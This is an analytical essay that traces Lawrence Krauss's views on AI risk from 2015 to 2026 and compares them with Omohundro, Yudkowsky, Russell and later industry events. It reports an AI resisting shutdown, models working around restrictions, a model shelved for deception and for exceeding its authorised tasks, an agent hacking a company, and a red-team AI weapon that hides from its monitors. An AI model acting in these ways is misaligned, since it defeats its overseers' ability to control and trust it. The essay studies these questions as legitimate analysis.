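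He also rejected some people's fear that powerful AI would inevitably escape control. "This is not true", he wrote, because even the most powerful machine has to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. As an example, he said that the entire universe, working as one quantum computer since the big bang, could not have discovered a 500-bit cryptographic key. That key is too short for his claim. The physicist Seth Lloyd, whose analysis he was using, put the universe's total at about 10¹²⁰ operations. Trying all 2⁵⁰⁰ keys one at a time would take about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ steps, but a quantum search needs only about the square root of that, or 2 × 10⁷⁵. A 1,000-bit key would be long enough and would take very little more computation to use, so his principle that physical laws limit even the most powerful machine still holds.

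Most attackers get around a lock through faulty software or a person who gives away a password, so a stronger lock would not stop them. Omohundro admitted that the computer systems of his day were "woefully inadequate", and he wanted to replace them with software that engineers had mathematically proved correct and secure. He also listed the autonomous missiles, drones and robot submarines that had appeared in 2014, and expected military and economic arms races to push such systems into use sooner than anyone would otherwise want. He believed people could keep control if they did a great deal of work first, but that they would be under pressure to skip it.

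### What they wanted people to do

In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, Tallinn (2015) wanted AI researchers to "do our homework" as scientists had on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Those scientists prepared a report, LA-602, on whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. Tallinn called it probably the first piece of research on existential risk and dated it to six months before the first nuclear test in July 1945. The report is dated August 1946, although the project's physicists had worked on the question before the test.

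The precedent suits the attitude Tallinn wanted, but the physicists had a much easier task. They knew which reactions could spread through air and could compare the energy released with the energy lost. Nobody in 2015 had such equations for a superintelligent machine, and Tallinn noted that AI is harder to analyse because it can develop further technologies. An AI version of LA-602 would have needed years of research before anyone could begin the calculation.

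The whole group faced the difficult question of whether that research could usefully start in 2015. Yudkowsky conceded that the AI of the time was not clever enough to show most of the problems he foresaw, so nobody could test a solution to them, which is a serious reason for waiting. Bostrom had a partial answer. He wanted to make early progress, but also to draw talented people into the field, mainly from mathematics and theoretical computer science, so that they would already be there when the problem became clearer. He was less gloomy than Yudkowsky and allowed that there might be an easy solution or that things might work out with no special effort.

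The agenda that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drew up avoids much of the difficulty, because a large part of it concerns ordinary systems. It covers unemployment, the legal liability of self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons. The technical part has four headings:

- Verification: did the engineers build the system right?
- Validity: did they build the right system? The vacuum cleaner fails here.
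- Security: can outsiders manipulate it?
- Control: if the engineers got it wrong, can they still fix it?

Each has a short-term version for cars and weapons and a long-term version for machines that surpass people at most tasks. The paper is cautious about the intelligence explosion. It quotes a panel that the main American association of AI researchers set up in 2008–09. The panel's members were sceptical of an explosion overall but still wanted research on how to understand complex systems and limit unexpected behaviour. Someone who shared all of Krauss's opinions could have supported most of this programme.

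Russell had inverse reinforcement learning in mind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine has a reward function and learns how to behave so as to earn the most reward. In the inverse version, the machine observes someone's behavior and works out what reward that person seems to be pursuing. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee in some circumstances, but does not come to value coffee for itself. Its aim is to help the owner get what the owner values, and it has to learn what that is.

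Russell expected this to be hard, because people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed. A man who burns his toast every day may like it burnt or may be a bad cook, and his behaviour alone does not settle which. Russell also admitted that nobody knew how far small errors about human values would grow in importance as machines became more capable. Even so, he gave five reasons for optimism:

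1. There is a vast record of what people do and of how other people judge it.
2. Machines can share what they learn about the values that people have in common.
3. Companies have strong economic incentives to solve the problem before they put robots into homes.
4. Learning what people value does not seem harder in itself than learning how the rest of the world works.
5. Designers can make a machine very uncertain about human values and averse to risk, so that it asks at length before it does anything serious.

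The fifth is the most promising because it also weakens the drive that Omohundro described. In the formula above, the machine is sure that its work is worth *V*. A machine that is unsure what its owner wants has to consider that its work may have negative value, and the owner's reaching for the off switch is evidence that it does.

The third reason is the closest to Krauss's outlook, but it covers only some of the danger. A company whose robot ruins the carpet will lose customers and fix the robot. It has much less incentive to look for a fault like the one in Yudkowsky's story, where customers are delighted with the product until the machine is powerful enough to do something else. Yudkowsky thought nobody had a full solution to such faults "even in principle", and Russell proposed a direction for research that he did not claim to have finished.

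## Krauss's later views and the record since 2015

Krauss's overall judgement of AI hardly changed in the ten years after the Edge essay, though his reasons and his list of worries did. In an undated Big Think interview, *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Fear a Robot Apocalypse*, he said the dangers came mostly from people assuming that their devices "are more capable than they are and don't need more control and monitoring". The interview is probably from the first half of 2015, because Krauss mentions that someone had just written to him in surprise at his elevator example, and by June a blogger had described his disagreement with the entrepreneur Elon Musk and with Hawking in *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking likely wrong to fear advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

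The interview gives a better account of control than the essay, since people keep control by watching what the machine does, not by having written its initial algorithms. But Krauss warned only against overestimating machines. People can also underestimate a machine, and a developer who does will build weak barriers around it. Krauss's own example of how little machines could do was that nobody could get a robot to fold laundry.

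He expected intelligent machines to be good company because he thought a machine that learns from experience would develop many of the characteristics we associate with being human, and he saw no reason to exclude empathy or emotion. Yudkowsky's argument applies here, since a machine can learn a great deal about what people feel without coming to care about it. Krauss did not explain why learning would also make it care.

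In the interview, Krauss also came closer to describing an intelligence explosion than in anything else he said that year. He had "no doubt" that conscious machines could evolve, potentially faster than humans, and he allowed that machines might improve much faster than society could cope with. He illustrated the second point with diners in a New York restaurant staring at their phones.

### The 2017 workshop

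On 24–26 February 2017, Krauss, Tallinn and Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory, held a workshop at Arizona State University called "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes". Musk and Tallinn paid for it. Krauss disagreed with many of the participants, who included researchers from FLI, MIRI and Bostrom's institute, according to CSER, which sent two people. Planning had begun about two years earlier, so Krauss was working on the event not long after he told Edge's readers that he did not share most of the concerns about AI.

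A Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral describes how the event worked. About 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists each had to submit beforehand a realistic worst case set five to 25 years ahead. The organisers picked the best entries, and the people who wrote them led the panels. On each panel, a red team of about four experts planned the attack and a blue team of similar size tried to stop it.

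Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, presented a cyber weapon that hides, resists every attempt to remove it and spreads from its target to the wider internet. The blue team argued that such an advanced AI would need a lot of computing power and communication, which would give it away. The red team answered that the attackers could hide the activity, for instance behind an addictive video game that innocent people were playing. John Launchbury of DARPA, the US military's research agency, thought the blue team had not defended well. The team had a better response to a scheme to manipulate the stock market, proposing to recognise attackers from a database of known tricks, as antivirus software does.

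Most of these scenarios involve people misusing AI, and machines with unintended goals of their own hardly appear. Krauss could therefore help run the workshop without giving up his 120-year estimate. Still, the workshop's 25-year limit shows that he thought AI well short of a conscious mind could do serious harm. The essay hardly raises that possibility outside its passage on weapons. By then he chaired the *Bulletin*'s board of sponsors, and he said that some of what he saw had "informed" his thinking about whether to move the Doomsday Clock closer to midnight. He added that some things people think of as cataclysmic "may turn out to be just fine".

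### From "neither artificial nor intelligent" to "policed or stopped"

Krauss was still unimpressed by AI in 2025. In Blaze News' *'Neither artificial nor intelligent'* (2025), based on an interview that July, he said that AI was neither artificial nor intelligent "at this point" and that artificial general intelligence was a long way off. He said chatbots "beautifully regurgitate" what they find online. His main fear was now economic. He expected AI to displace many workers while the wealth went to a few very rich people and companies, and he warned of "huge dislocations of society". Krauss had not mentioned unemployment in 2015, though Norvig had put it at the top of his list.

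The two halves of that interview are in some tension. A program that only repeats what it has read can replace some workers, since plenty of office work is repetition. But to displace enough of them to dislocate society, it would have to do a large share of all paid work, and a program that could do that would be most of the way to the general intelligence he considered distant.

In 2026 Krauss commented mostly in his newsletter, *Critical Mass*, and on the podcast he records with the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. In February, in the notes to *The Origins Podcast with Lawrence Krauss*, he sorted the recent claims of AI proofs into hype, rediscovery and "what might genuinely be changing" in how mathematicians search for results. In April, Krauss (2026), in *What's New in Science With Sabine and Lawrence*, called heat generation in computers "perhaps the biggest problem in AI now". In 2015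 he had cited computers' power consumption to argue that thinking machines were far away. He now treated it as an engineering problem, in machines that companies were already running, that a new discovery in materials might solve.

The same episode covered Sid Sijbrandij, a technology executive with inoperable cancer of the spine, who hired scientists to analyze his data with AI and make vaccines matched to his genes. He had been free of cancer for a year. It is impossible to tell from one patient who had several treatments at once how much the AI contributed, but Krauss took the case as a sign of what AI and genetic medicine might do together, much as he had hoped in 2015.

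The tone changed in September. On the 12th Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Choe reports in *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM* that he warned AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet within six to twelve months. This is close to Fisher's 2017 scenario, but here the warning came from the maker of the software. Two days later Krauss asked in the title of a post whether the time had come for AI "to be actively policed or stopped". He wrote that he had been sceptical over the years about fears that AI would destroy civilisation, but was raising the question because of two recent results from Anthropic.

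That is a real change for someone who had seen nothing worse than a partnership we could end, though it is easy to overstate. In his 23 September podcast notes for the Origins Project Foundation, the non-profit behind his show, he separated "real concerns and imaginary concerns" about Amodei's post and about an OpenAI agent that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He concluded that things were "neither as bad, nor as good as they might seem". In August he had listed AI beside nuclear weapons among the "standard existential threats", but only to suggest that something else might be more urgent.

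### Machines doing science

Krauss ended his 2015 essay by wondering when a machine would win a Nobel Prize. Two of the 2024 prizes involved AI, but both went to people. Mounk notes in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that Hinton shared the physics prize with John Hopfield. It recognised their work on artificial neural networks, which goes back to the 1980s, so it honoured the invention of a tool. The chemistry prize is nearer to what Krauss had in mind. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of it to Demis Hassabis, one of the DeepMind founders who wrote for Edge, and his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The program made the predictions, but people chose the problem and designed the program to solve it.

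Mathematics offers stronger evidence, because the systems are general and a computer can check their output. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Scientific American reported that there were rumours among mathematicians about where the proof had come from, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Krauss and Hossenfelder set out to "deconstruct the hype" around the announcement.

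Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

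Krauss's description may have fit the chatbots of July 2025, but it does not fit the systems of late 2026, because a machine cannot regurgitate a proof that did not exist. His question about what machines will find interesting is still open, since Bernhard Riemann chose this problem and a mathematician steered the machine towards it. Physics also depends on experiments, the first of Dietterich's four steps, and a proof checker cannot replace those. In November 2025, on the podcast *Into the Impossible* (2025), Krauss and its host, the cosmologist Brian Keating, were still discussing whether AI can ever discover new laws of physics.

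None of this settles whether the machines are conscious. Landymore's *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (2026) reports that Hinton thinks they are. IFLScience's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2026) recommends taking such claims "with a mountain of salt". The Lean files would be the same whether or not the machines were conscious, so the proof isn't evidence for or against Hinton's view.

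Krauss can therefore still maintain that machines are not "competitive with consciousness", as he put it in 2015, but doing so would help his argument little. A system that can settle a question mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years is relevant to the worriers' case whether or not it experiences anything.

### Keeping control and ending the partnership

The evidence from 2026 goes against the first of Krauss's two arguments about control and partly supports the second. The first was that people stay in charge because they create the conditions and the initial algorithms. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that some of their models had acted on their own (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions that Claude had taken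 on real websites during tests and in the company's own work. Anthropic's engineers had created both the conditions and the algorithms, but in most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the cases are very different from Omohundro's machine that guards its off switch. A model that gets round an obstacle to finish its task may have no interest in its own survival. But Omohundro's argument also begins with a machine trying to finish a task, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing. The roboticist Joshua Bongard had written for Edge that the more leeway people give thinking machines in pursuing their goals, the more dangerous the machines will be (reprinted in Bensinger 2015, *What to think about machines that think*). Anthropic was still able to take that leeway away, as Krauss would have predicted,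 and responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

His second argument was that people can end a partnership that does more harm than good. OpenAI did something like this in September, when it shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

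This is good evidence for Pinker's picture of engineers correcting machines at every stage. OpenAI's testers found the fault while the company still controlled the model, whereas the developers in Yudkowsky's smiling-faces scenario saw nothing wrong until it was too late. But this case was about as easy as such cases get. No customer depended on GPT-6.1 Astra yet, and OpenAI lost only one model and a few weeks, since it released a successor in November. Other faults might not show up in tests.

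Ending the partnership would be much harder. Joe Benton, who resigned from a safety team at Anthropic in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are caught in a race. They think that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and that if they go on, they may take part in enormous harm. Bach had predicted this pressure in 2015. In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, as Fortune (2026) reports. They evidently felt the same pressure, since they would have had less reason to write to the government if they believed their employers could simply slow down.

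### Runaway progress

AI that helps to build AI can cause an intelligence explosion only if each improvement shortens the wait for the next. In October 2026 Google DeepMind looked for this effect in its own work and reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

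In that account, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them, which helps to explain the result. Suppose all changes involve equal work, the other 12% now take no time, and the 88% take as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.88 of the original time, so it goes only 1 ÷ 0.88, or 1.14, times as fast. The true gain in coding is probably larger, because AI also speeds up the changes that people steer. But the calculation shows how much the remaining human work limits the overall speedup. Writing code is also only part of the research, and experiments have to wait for computers.

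The company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts can be true. AI may have become more useful between the period the company measured and the interview. It may also be a major factor without speeding up progress, if it is offsetting a decline in other sources of improvement. The October account deserves more weight on the question of speed, because it rests on measurements and Kavukcuoglu gave an executive's impression of his own products.

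Steady progress is also a problem for some of the sceptics. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs a laboratory at MIT, wrote in his Edge essay that exponential growth usually reaches its limits at about the time people start making exaggerated claims and warnings, and that this was happening to AI in 2015. Eleven years later, AI had not reached those limits. Dietterich's analysis has held up better. He thought the dangerous step was giving machines the autonomy and resources to produce their own successors, and people at Google DeepMind still kept most of that autonomy and those resources for themselves.

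### Nuclear command

Krauss thought that with enough safeguards, machines would not necessarily make worse decisions than people, even in war. Governments have declined to try this with nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them, according to the White House's summary of the meeting. It was the first time the American and Chinese leaders had jointly said so. The commitment is one sentence long, includes no way to verify it and does not bind the other nuclear powers. It also allows machines to advise the person who decides.

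Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, examined how language models handle such crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out strategic attacks were rare, but no model chose to give in, however badly it was losing.

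These results count against assuming that a machine will be cautious by default, but they are weaker evidence against Krauss. The study had only twenty-one games, nobody's life depended on the outcome, and a model trained on many war stories may imitate them in a simulated crisis. No people played the same games, so the study cannot show that leaders would have done better. Payne's models also acted without the redundancies and safeguards that Krauss made a condition. A fair test of his claim would compare people and machines within the same system of checks, and there have been too few real nuclear crises to provide one.

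### The Future of Life Institute's answer

While Krauss moved from "What, me worry?" to asking whether AI needs to be stopped, FLI's position shifted further. In 2015, FLI published an open letter asking for research. In 2023, it called for a six-month pause in development. In October 2025, its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Russell signed the statement, along with actors, faith leaders, business founders and former national security officials.

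The statement holds superintelligence to the standard in Aguirre's collider comparison, which is much stricter than the fire-insurance reasoning behind the 2015 letter. It is short and leaves the hardest questions open, such as who would judge whether a consensus exists and how governments would detect a laboratory that ignored the ban. It does not cover AI systems now in use, so someone could sign it and still share all of Krauss's enthusiasm for self-driving cars and AI-designed vaccines.

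In September 2026 Aguirre, now FLI's president, told Choe that AI companies and their employees had realised they were building Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and that "in winning the race to Skynet, nobody wins". In 2015 he had thought that even general-purpose AI was unlikely to arrive within thirty years.
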